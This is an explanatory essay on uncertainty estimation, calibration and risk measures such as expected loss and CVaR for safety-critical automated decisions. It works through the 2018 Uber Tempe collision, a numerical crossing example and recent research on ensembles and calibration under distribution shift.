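# Risk measures and uncertainty in safety-critical decisions by AI agents

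## Why one best prediction is not enough for a dangerous decision

Many machines now act on the output of learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. These components recognise objects for driverless cars, estimate how a patient will respond to a treatment, and forecast conditions inside industrial plants. Their outputs are sometimes wrong, and in these settings an error can injure or kill someone. Researchers who study uncertainty and risk measures therefore look at how to estimate the likelihood of various errors and how an automated agent should act on those estimates. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is (higher is worse), and a risk measure turns a probability distribution of losses into one number so that an agent can compare actions. The simplest risk measure is the average, and much of the field is a debate about when the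 average is good enough.

Driverless taxis now raise this problem on public roads. Compton counted 14 cities where the public can ride with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company (*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

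### The decision problem

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes the problem using four ingredients: a state s that the agent cannot see, an observation o that it can see, an action a that it chooses, and a loss ℓ(s, a) determined by the state and the action. (Simeone works with utilities, where higher is better; a loss is a utility with the sign reversed.) For a car, the state might be whether the shape ahead is a person, the observation is the data from its cameras and other sensors, and the actions include braking and carrying on. The actions can also include declining to act, passing the decision to a human, or taking a default whose loss is predictable whatever the state is.

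To act on the best prediction is to find the most probable state given the observation and then take the action that would be best if that state were certain. What the action would cost in any other state drops out of the calculation. The alternative keeps the posterior p(s | o), the probability of each possible state given the observation, and computes an expected loss for each action:

L(a | o) = Σₛ p(s | o) · ℓ(s, a)

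The agent then takes the action with the smallest L. Simeone derives this rule from the aim of keeping the average loss low across all situations. That average is taken over observations, and the agent can choose a different action for each one, so it minimises the overall average by minimising L for each observation. An agent concerned only with the average therefore needs nothing from the observation beyond the posterior, but in general it needs the whole posterior, not just the peak.

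The most probable state is the best answer when the only task is to name the state and every wrong answer has a loss of 1, because the expected loss of naming s is then 1 − p(s | o). Sorting holiday photographs roughly fits these conditions, but driving doesn't, because mistaking a person for a shadow can do far more harm than mistaking a shadow for a person.

### What makes a setting safety-critical

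ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A product can therefore be safe and still carry some risk, as every product does, though the guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so the tolerable probability of death may differ between industries. For example, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) notes that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

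Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety also makes explicit a requirement that the ISO/IEC wording leaves implicit. For outcomes severe enough to count as harms, a system should minimise both the expected harm and the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could in principle reduce. (Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.) An engineer can calculate an average and trust it if they know that three in a hundred unclear shapes at a certain corner are people, but not if they have no idea what the proportion is.

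They used this definition to criticise empirical risk minimisation, the standard machine learning method, which selects the model with the lowest average loss on a set of training examples. The loss usually measures how far a prediction is from the true value and does not account for injury. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model handles in use, or they may include none from rare regions, where the model's output then depends on assumptions built into its form. A deployed system also handles only a finite number of cases, so its actual losses can far exceed the long-run average, even if the model minimises that average.

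### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV driven by software still in development, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's logs. The timeline below condenses the one in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

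| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
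| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for objects of its class. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the way. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the software assumed the goal of travelling along that lane. The forecasts therefore switched between an object standing still and one moving along the neighbouring lane, while the woman was walking across the road.

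The constant relabelling can be read as evidence of uncertainty, because a classifier that changes its answer several times in a second or so has no firm basis for any of its answers. A vehicle that carried more than one hypothesis forward could have slowed down for that reason alone. This reading goes further than the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had not adequately managed the known limitations of its software. Uber also made some repairs that needed no probabilities, such as changing the software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian means to cross mid-block.

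The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. By design, it then held off braking for one second of "action suppression" while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but nothing alerted the operator that this second had begun. Uber had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. When the delay ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the design did not permit full braking just to make an impact less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

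Uber's engineers had decided in advance how to trade false alarms against missed hazards, and their design treated a slow collision as no better than a fast one. These choices implied losses for each outcome, though nobody seems to have written them down as numbers.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed. This kind of situation was not new. Uber's vehicles had covered that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber later simulated the same scene with revised software, which braked more than four seconds before the original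 moment of impact and avoided the collision. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case, because the revisions were prompted by the crash being simulated.

### The crossing example

The arithmetic of such a choice is easier to follow with invented numbers. A vehicle approaches a crossing and its sensors return an unclear shape. The model assigns a probability of 97% to "shadow" and 3% to "person". The vehicle can proceed, slow or stop, with these losses:

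| Action | Loss if shadow | Loss if person | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Slow | 5 | 100 | 7.85 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Stopping is not free, because it delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind. (Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that NTSB lists for Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber. The figures don't establish that braking was to blame.)

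A vehicle that acts on the best single prediction, "shadow", proceeds, because proceeding causes no loss if the shape is a shadow. But the expected loss from proceeding is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, while the expected loss from slowing is 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 7.85. Stopping causes a loss of 20 whether or not the shape is a shadow. A vehicle that minimises expected loss therefore slows down.

If p is the probability of a person, proceeding has an average loss of 1,000p and slowing has an average loss of 5 + 95p. Slowing has the lower average loss once p exceeds about 0.55%, and stopping has the lowest once p exceeds roughly 15.8%. The best single prediction does not change from a shadow to a person until p reaches 50%. So for any p between 0.55% and 50%, a vehicle that follows its best prediction drives on even though slowing or stopping would have a lower average loss. This range includes cases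 where the model is 99% sure of a shadow.

Slowing has the lower average loss because its loss is small in 97 cases out of a hundred. In the other three, its loss is 100, five times that of stopping. Someone who gives those bad cases more weight than the average does might prefer to stop, and value at risk and conditional value at risk are two common ways of adding that weight. The choice also depends on the 3% probability that the shape is a person. If one in five such shapes were really a person, slowing would have an average loss of 24 and stopping would be the better choice.

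### The case for a risk measure

Agrell, Hafver and colleagues (2018) made a general version of this case in *AI + Safety*, published by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, offshore structures and other industrial systems. They first observed that machine learning had its great successes in consumer markets, where small gains add up over many customers and a wrong recommendation does hardly any damage. Their argument is based on three ways in which high-risk engineering differs from those markets.

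The first premise is that wrong predictions are less tolerable when they could lead to catastrophe. Accuracy, the usual measure, counts errors without considering their severity. A model that is right 99% of the time may therefore be of little use if the remaining 1% brings severe consequences, and in the crossing example this follows from simple arithmetic.

Critical consequences tend to come from tail events, the rare and extreme cases for which data are scarce. A model learned from data is therefore least reliable in the cases where its errors matter most. To illustrate this, Agrell and colleagues simulated about 8,500 golf shots from a professional tournament on Earth, which a data-driven caddy could use to learn which clubs to recommend. On the moon, where the thin atmosphere makes spin irrelevant, the club with the shortest range on Earth has the longest. No amount of data from Earth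 would reveal this, but it follows directly from the ball's equation of motion.

The third premise is that models flexible enough to fit complicated data are often too complex for a person to understand. The main way left to refute such a model is therefore to find observations that contradict its predictions, and there may be no observations in the dangerous region.

Agrell and colleagues conclude from these premises that the objective a model optimises should contain a risk measure that penalises errors according to their consequences, and that the model should treat uncertainty rigorously and output a distribution instead of a single best estimate. They add that an expected value can hide information about potential catastrophes. In the crossing example, proceeding has the same expected loss as an action that always results in a loss of exactly 30, but only proceeding can kill somebody.

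I think the case against acting on a best prediction alone has no serious problems when some errors do more harm than others.

(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "The case against acting on best predictions is sound once the losses are unequal.")

The case for using a risk measure other than the average is weaker. If the losses are stated honestly, the average already makes the vehicle slow down, and a defender of averages can reply that anyone who thinks 1,000 is too small a loss for a death should use a larger number. The scarcity of tail data is also an argument against measures that concentrate on the tail, since they rely on the probabilities that the data support least. Avoiding opacity does not guarantee safety either, since the rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed the braking at Tempe were legible design choices and still failed.

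Agrell and colleagues propose making up for the shortage of data by generating more from causal knowledge. Engineers run physical simulations of dangerous scenarios, fit a fast approximation that also estimates its own error, and direct further simulations towards the boundary between safe operation and failure. In their demonstration, the search converges on conditions where the probability of failure is 1%. They limit the proposal to problems where causal knowledge is available at least in principle. The motion of a golf ball or a tipping car qualifies, but it is much less clear that a pedestrian's behaviour does, because no equation of motion covers the decision to step off a kerb. *AI + Safety* is a position paper from DNV, a company that sells assurance. It illustrates the approach with worked examples but does not test whether systems built this way have fewer accidents. DNV later developed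 its position into assurance guidance.

Industry has been slow to adopt even the modest part of the advice. In 2025, Havtil, Norway's regulator for offshore petroleum safety, reported finding examples of weak risk management in the development and use of AI systems. It told companies that it expects them to account for the technology's uncertainty.

Two questions remain. The first is how the agent should decide, which includes where the probabilities come from, which risk measure to apply to them, and what the agent should do when it can trust neither. The second is what a developer must show before putting the system into use. At the rate of Waymo rides in California in September, a failure that occurs once in a million rides would happen about every 20 days, so a system can perform well on nearly every trip and still fail often enough to concern a regulator. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe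 into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

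## How learned models estimate what they do not know

The vehicle in the crossing example slows because its model gives a 3% probability that the shape is a person. A learned model has to estimate that probability, and the same 3% can describe two different situations.

Suppose dusk blurs a shape ahead of a vehicle, and the vehicle's model has learned from thousands of equally blurred shapes, 3% of which were people. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training examples would only confirm the 3%. The vehicle therefore needs a margin for error, which it gets by slowing down. Now suppose the shape is in plain view but unlike almost anything in the training data, and two explanations fit the data equally well. One implies that such shapes are never people, and the other that 6% of them are. The average is still 3%, but the doubt about which explanation is right is epistemic, meaning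 that more information could remove it.

An agent that must act at once and cares only about the average loss should slow down in both situations, at an expected loss of 7.85. The difference matters when the agent can find out more. If it learned that such shapes are never people, it would proceed at a loss of 0. If it learned that 6% of them are, it would slow down at an expected loss of 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 100 = 10.7. These average 5.35, so the information reduces the expected loss by 7.85 − 5.35 = 2.5, and the vehicle should seek it whenever doing so adds less than that to the loss. At dusk the same enquiry would not reduce the expected loss, because the answer would be 3% again.

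*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same choice for image classifiers. A person may be able to name an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, but if the picture does not show the object, nobody can name it and the remedy is to take another picture. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on what the agent has observed. A second look from another angle can reduce it, even though more training data cannot.

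### Three ways to produce an estimate

An ordinary neural network outputs probabilities, but it computes them from a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Other weights might fit the training data just as well and give different answers for a new input. Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are meant to account for these alternatives.

To build a Gaussian process, an engineer first chooses a covariance function, which specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs should resemble each other. The resemblance usually fades with the distance d between the inputs, over a typical length ℓ. This choice defines a probability distribution over whole functions. Conditioning on the data then favours the functions that pass close to the observed points, and the result is a mean and a variance for the output at any new input. Take a prior mean of 0, a prior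 variance of 1 and one exact observation y. With the common choice k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the prediction has

mean = k · y and variance = 1 − k²

The variance is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and 0.9999 at 3ℓ, where the mean is almost back to 0 whatever the observed value was.

Far from its data, a Gaussian process returns to the engineer's initial assumptions. This failure is fairly benign because the error bar widens, but its final width is the engineer's guess. If the length scale ℓ is too long, the error bar also widens too slowly with distance from the data. Exact computation becomes slow with large datasets, so engineers often put an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The model then measures distance between the network's internal features, and the network may give an unfamiliar object much the same features as a familiar one.

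A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution p(θ) over its weights θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each set of weights gives to the training data D, which yields the posterior p(θ | D). The prediction for a new observation o is an average over that posterior:

p(s | o, D) = ∫ p(s | o, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The spread of the individual predictions around this average is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Simeone notes that an agent which uses only the best-fitting weights discards this information, and that the average is reliable only if the assumed family of models and the prior are valid.

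Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights, so engineers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network many times on the same input, switching off random parts each time. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that several common approximations explore only one region of good weights, and that the choice of prior becomes quite arbitrary in a large network. Far from the training data, the spread of the predictions depends heavily on the region explored and the prior chosen, and is not guaranteed to grow. They also cite work by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks got larger, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

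A simpler method is to use an ensemble. Engineers train the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights, average the predictions, and treat the spread between them as epistemic uncertainty. The members are meant to agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere, and *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes them as behaving this way. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls ensembles the state of the art in large-scale settings, but reports that training M networks takes M times as much computation as training one. Ensembles also multiply the computation for each prediction, which is a serious drawback in a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

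The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction because they share an architecture and a dataset. Many networks use piecewise-linear units, which extrapolate linearly far from the data. This can push a classifier's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so members that extrapolate in the same wrong direction can all assign high confidence to the same wrong answer.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) proves that an ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian network whose prior is learned from the data. Combining the two methods does not always help. In experiments by Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, 2025), ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than plain ensembles on data from outside the training distribution, but large plain ensembles consistently did better on familiar data.

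### What physics adds

None of these methods can supply knowledge that is missing from both the data and the assumptions. The golf caddy of Agrell and colleagues, for example, learned from shots on Earth and then has to recommend a club on the moon. If its inputs don't include gravity and air density, a shot on the moon looks the same to it as a shot on Earth, and all three methods would give a narrow error bar around the wrong distance. If gravity and air density are inputs but never varied in training, the data still contain no information about their effect.

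The equation of motion does. On Earth, the longest shots come from clubs that launch the ball low and with little backspin, because backspin creates lift, which slows the ball's forward motion. Without air, a ball launched at speed v and angle θ over level ground travels

range = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is the strength of gravity. This range is greatest at 45 degrees, and at equal speed a launch at 24 degrees goes about twice as far as one at 11 degrees. The pitching wedge, which launches the ball high, therefore has the longest range on the moon.

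The equation does not describe how much golfers vary. Off-centre aim is random, and spin and launch angle depend partly on the club and partly on the swing. Agrell and colleagues propose learning this variation from data and using physics to extrapolate. Some epistemic uncertainty remains, because a golfer in a spacesuit would not swing as golfers do on Earth, but the engineers now know which assumption might fail.

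### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Once a system has several models, whether from an ensemble or from a posterior, it can try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The usual method relies on entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for an even bet between two outcomes. The split is

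entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Researchers treat the models' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The table applies this split to two models that each estimate the probability that a person is present.

| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
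| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0% | 6% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

When both models give 50%, none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. When one gives 10% and the other 90%, disagreement accounts for more than half of the total. The bottom two rows show the two situations at the crossing. The split is based on entropy, which doesn't account for how serious each error would be. In the last row, it attributes only about a sixth of the uncertainty to disagreement, although finding out which model is right would cut the expected loss by almost a third.

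### The case against the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average entropy of the current models, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited new data. These quantities can differ. The average entropy only estimates the entropy that would remain, and the estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce.

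Someone who knows nothing about a coin might consider every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The total entropy of the next toss is then 1 bit, and splitting it into chance and lack of knowledge attributes 0.72 bits to chance. But if the coin has two heads, enough tosses will remove all of the uncertainty, so none of it was due to chance. In simulations by Bickford Smith and colleagues, errors of this kind shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000. This is less helpful for rare accidents, which provide few observations.

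Another approach starts from the decision and defines the agent's uncertainty as the expected loss of its best available action, which is 7.85 at the crossing. This quantity is the variance when the task is to predict a number under squared error, and the entropy under a logarithmic loss on probabilities. The reducible part is how much a particular piece of new information would lower the expected loss on average, which was 2.5 in the example. The calculation at the start of this section required a loss table and some idea of what the agent might learn, but no general theory of two kinds of uncertainty. The weakness is that the engineer usually has to simulate the new information with the same imperfect model.

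The objection so far is conceptual, but De Jong and colleagues tested whether the split works in practice by adding one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size, which should raise the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. In the other, they swapped the labels of a growing share of the training examples, which should do the reverse. They ran both experiments on two sets of images, a table of wine data and a set of brain recordings.

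With the entropy split, each estimate generally rose with the kind of uncertainty it was supposed to measure. This alone does not show that the split separates the two kinds, because total uncertainty would also rise with each of them. The estimates also responded to the kind they were not supposed to measure. On one of the image sets, for example, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed flat.

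The best result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.974 with the errors due to small datasets and only 0.015 with the errors due to swapped labels. The aleatoric estimate, which should respond only to swapped labels, tracked them almost perfectly but also had a correlation of 0.947 with the errors due to small datasets. The separation failed when de Jong and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and adapted them to a smaller image set, which is a common way of building models. Both estimates then had correlations above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. These results describe whole datasets, and the separation could be worse for individual images.

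Jiménez and colleagues identify an error that no amount of agreement between models can reveal. Suppose that a network predicts a number together with the variance of its error. It learns that variance from the gaps between its predictions and the data, and on average

squared gap = noise variance + (systematic error)²

If the noise variance is 1 and the network's predictions are consistently off by 3, it will learn a variance of 10 and treat all of it as noise. The other members of an ensemble will tend to make the same error, so they will disagree little. Jiménez and colleagues produced this failure with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, overestimated the noise and showed little epistemic uncertainty in the region where it was most wrong and where a better model would have helped.

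Ensembles also miss part of the variation they are meant to measure. All the members learn from the same dataset, so their spread reflects their random starting weights but not which data happened to be collected. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. The full spread was larger than a normal ensemble's, and the other methods they tried underestimated it too.

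When models that fit the data equally well contradict each other, an agent has good reason to slow down or seek more information. Agreement is much less informative, since the models may all be making the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error, on held-out data or with experts. Disagreement also helps in choosing which new examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues find it better for that purpose than total entropy, even though it is a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

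A designer can also leave the two labels aside and compare the actions on offer, including the action of finding out more. That comparison still needs probabilities that match the world, and a model's own uncertainty cannot show whether they do. (Credal sets and conformal prediction represent uncertainty in other ways, but they too need a check against real outcomes.)

### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. Among all the shapes to which a calibrated model assigns a 3% probability of being a person, 3% are people. In symbols, where p̂ is the forecast probability,

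P(person | p̂ = p) = p for every p that the model outputs

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. Suppose that 3% of unclear shapes at the crossing are people. A model that outputs 3% for every shape, regardless of sensor data, is perfectly calibrated, and a vehicle that relies on it will slow down for every shape, at an average loss of 7.85. A better model might sort the shapes into two equal groups, with forecasts of 0% and 6%. If those forecasts are calibrated, the average loss falls to 5.35. A model that always identified the shapes correctly would also be calibrated, and would reduce the average loss to 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, because the vehicle would stop for people and proceed past shadows.

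What calibration does guarantee is that the agent can take the forecast at face value. Simeone gives a short proof. Group together all the situations in which the model outputs the same forecast q. An agent that sees only the forecast cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to choose one action for the whole group. The true average loss of an action a in that group is

Σₛ (true frequency of s in the group) · ℓ(s, a) = Σₛ q(s) · ℓ(s, a)

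The two sides are equal because calibration makes the true frequencies equal to q. The action that looks best according to the forecast is therefore the best one for every group. No other way of using the forecast gives a lower average loss, though a better forecast might. The agent also knows its average loss in advance. The guarantee covers only averages, so the chosen action may still be bad for a particular shape.

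A small calibration error can greatly increase losses. Suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability of a person for shapes that are people 3% of the time. At 0.5%, proceeding has an expected loss of 5 and slowing has an expected loss of 5.475, so the vehicle proceeds. Its true average loss is 30, almost four times what it would have been if the model had output 3% and the vehicle had slowed.

This mistake would barely change the most common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability, take the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more predictions. For a classifier, they usually look only at the most probable label, which here is "shadow". Its stated probability is 99.5% and its true frequency is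 97%, so the gap is just 2.5 percentage points. Simeone adds that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. A low calibration error is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right near the thresholds where the agent's decision changes.

Engineers can improve calibration after training by fitting a simple correction to held-out labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a classifier's probabilities by a single number, T, and values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. Both corrections take little compute, but they assume that the held-out examples resemble the cases the system will meet in use.

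### Calibration when conditions change

That assumption often fails. Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019 with an influential comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find it, even though models have changed a great deal.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of temperature scaling on satellite images, with the temperature T fitted to clear images. Under heavy cloud, the calibration error of one model was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction could not have helped, because the clear images held no information about how the model behaves under cloud. An ensemble only partly reduced the error. A Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, which fits the tendency of Gaussian processes to fall back on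 their prior.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that detect objects around a car, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They used normal data from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving scenes, to fit corrections, then tested the corrections on versions of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated confidence in a detection and the share of detections with that confidence that were correct.

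| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression for each class of object | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On corrupted data, the standard correction (middle row) still kept the error well below that of the uncorrected detectors. But the error was more than twice as large as on normal data for the camera system, and almost four times as large for lidar. A developer who had measured calibration only in normal conditions would have greatly underestimated the error on corrupted data.

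The bottom row shows Beemelmanns and colleagues' method, which uses the detector's internal features to estimate how familiar each detected object is and adjusts the confidence accordingly. The gain over the standard correction is small in these tests. It was larger when they fitted the corrections on scenes from Boston and tested the camera system in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points. Changing city is a more realistic test than corrupting the data artificially.

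Using an ensemble of six camera networks did not help. Even on normal data, the ensemble had a calibration error of 9.1 points, slightly worse than the single uncorrected network, and it detected objects less accurately. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the boxes drawn by different networks, which tends to lump neighbouring objects together. The calibration error also covers only the objects that the system detected, so a pedestrian whom the system missed altogether does not affect it.

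Ensembles did better on medical images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical. They tested the models under natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue samples stained by a different protocol. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, both on familiar data and after the shift. Models adapted from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of adapted models did best overall. The difference from the driving test probably comes more from the task than from ensembling itself. Averaging several probabilities for one image is easy, but combining object detections first requires matching the boxes that belong to the same object.

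Adding about 10% unrelated texture images to the held-back examples improved the calibration of single models after a shift, but often worsened it for ensembles. Methods designed for shifted data did not reliably outperform simpler ones, and improvements in calibration on shifted data often worsened calibration on familiar data. A hospital would therefore need to know which conditions it expects before choosing a method, and would still have to test the result on its own scanners.

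Research on robots is at an earlier stage. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a robot is calibrated if, for example, it completes 80% of the tasks for which its confidence is 80%. The models do not output a probability of completing the task, so Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities that a model gave to its chosen movements, usually before the robot had moved. This average measures confidence in the next movement and only indirectly the chance of finishing the task. Averaging the confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction consistently reduced the calibration error. Some components of a movement were systematically overconfident and others underconfident, so Zollo and Zemel also corrected each one separately. They ran all their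 tests in simulation, on models adapted to the tasks being tested.

To decide when to stop or call for help, a robot may need only a score that tends to be higher before failures than before successes, rather than calibrated probabilities. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, produce such a score by making small random changes to a trained model's weights and measuring how much the proposed movements then differ. This gives some of the benefit of an ensemble without extra training. In simulated tasks under several kinds of distribution shift, the method detected failures better than drawing repeated movements from the unchanged model, which mostly captures the randomness of a single model's output. On a real robot with an unfamiliar object, it was competitive with other methods. Such a score can rank situations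 by how doubtful they are, but someone still has to choose the level at which the robot stops, based on how often failures occur at each level and how much harm they do.

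## Measures of risk between the average and the worst case

Calibrated probabilities do not determine how cautious an agent should be. At the crossing, a vehicle that minimises its average loss slows down, while one that prepares for the worst case stops for every unclear shape. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider both approaches unsuitable for a driverless car. A passenger would hardly be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average, and a car whose goal was never to crash would not drive at all. Engineers have therefore borrowed measures from finance and decision theory that lie between the average and the worst case.

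### Six measures at the crossing

Let Z be the random loss that follows from an action. The two extremes are the expected loss, E[Z], and the worst case, which is the largest value Z can take. Mean-variance adds a penalty for spread to the average:

mean-variance = E[Z] + λ · Var[Z]

Harry Markowitz made the trade-off between average and variance famous in the 1950s as a way to choose investments. But the variance also penalises unusually low losses. Wang and Chapman note in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) that this makes it a poor measure of risk for flood control, where unusually low water is not a concern.

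Entropic risk magnifies large losses before averaging them, then takes a logarithm to return to the original units:

entropic risk = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θZ)], with θ > 0

For small θ, the entropic risk measure is close to E[Z] + (θ/2) · Var[Z], and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) traces risk-aware control back to this measure, which Howard and Matheson applied to sequences of decisions in 1972.

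Value at risk and conditional value at risk concentrate on the tail:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

The integral averages the losses over the worst α share of outcomes. The table shows all six measures for the crossing, where the shape has a 3% probability of being a person.

| Measure | Proceed | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
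| Expected loss | 30 | 7.85 | 20 | Slow |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | Stop |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 2,940 | 34.1 | 20 | Stop |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 930 | 34.8 | 20 | Stop |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Proceed |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 600 | 62 | 20 | Stop |

The settings matter. With λ = 0.01 or θ = 0.01, the vehicle would slow down instead of stopping.

A vehicle that minimises VaR drives on because all the danger is in the 5% of outcomes that VaR ignores. VaR would still be 0 if the loss from hitting a person were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. If α were just below 3%, the three VaR values would be 1,000, 100 and 20, and the vehicle would stop. As α rises past 3%, the vehicle switches directly from stopping to driving on, and no value of α makes it slow down.

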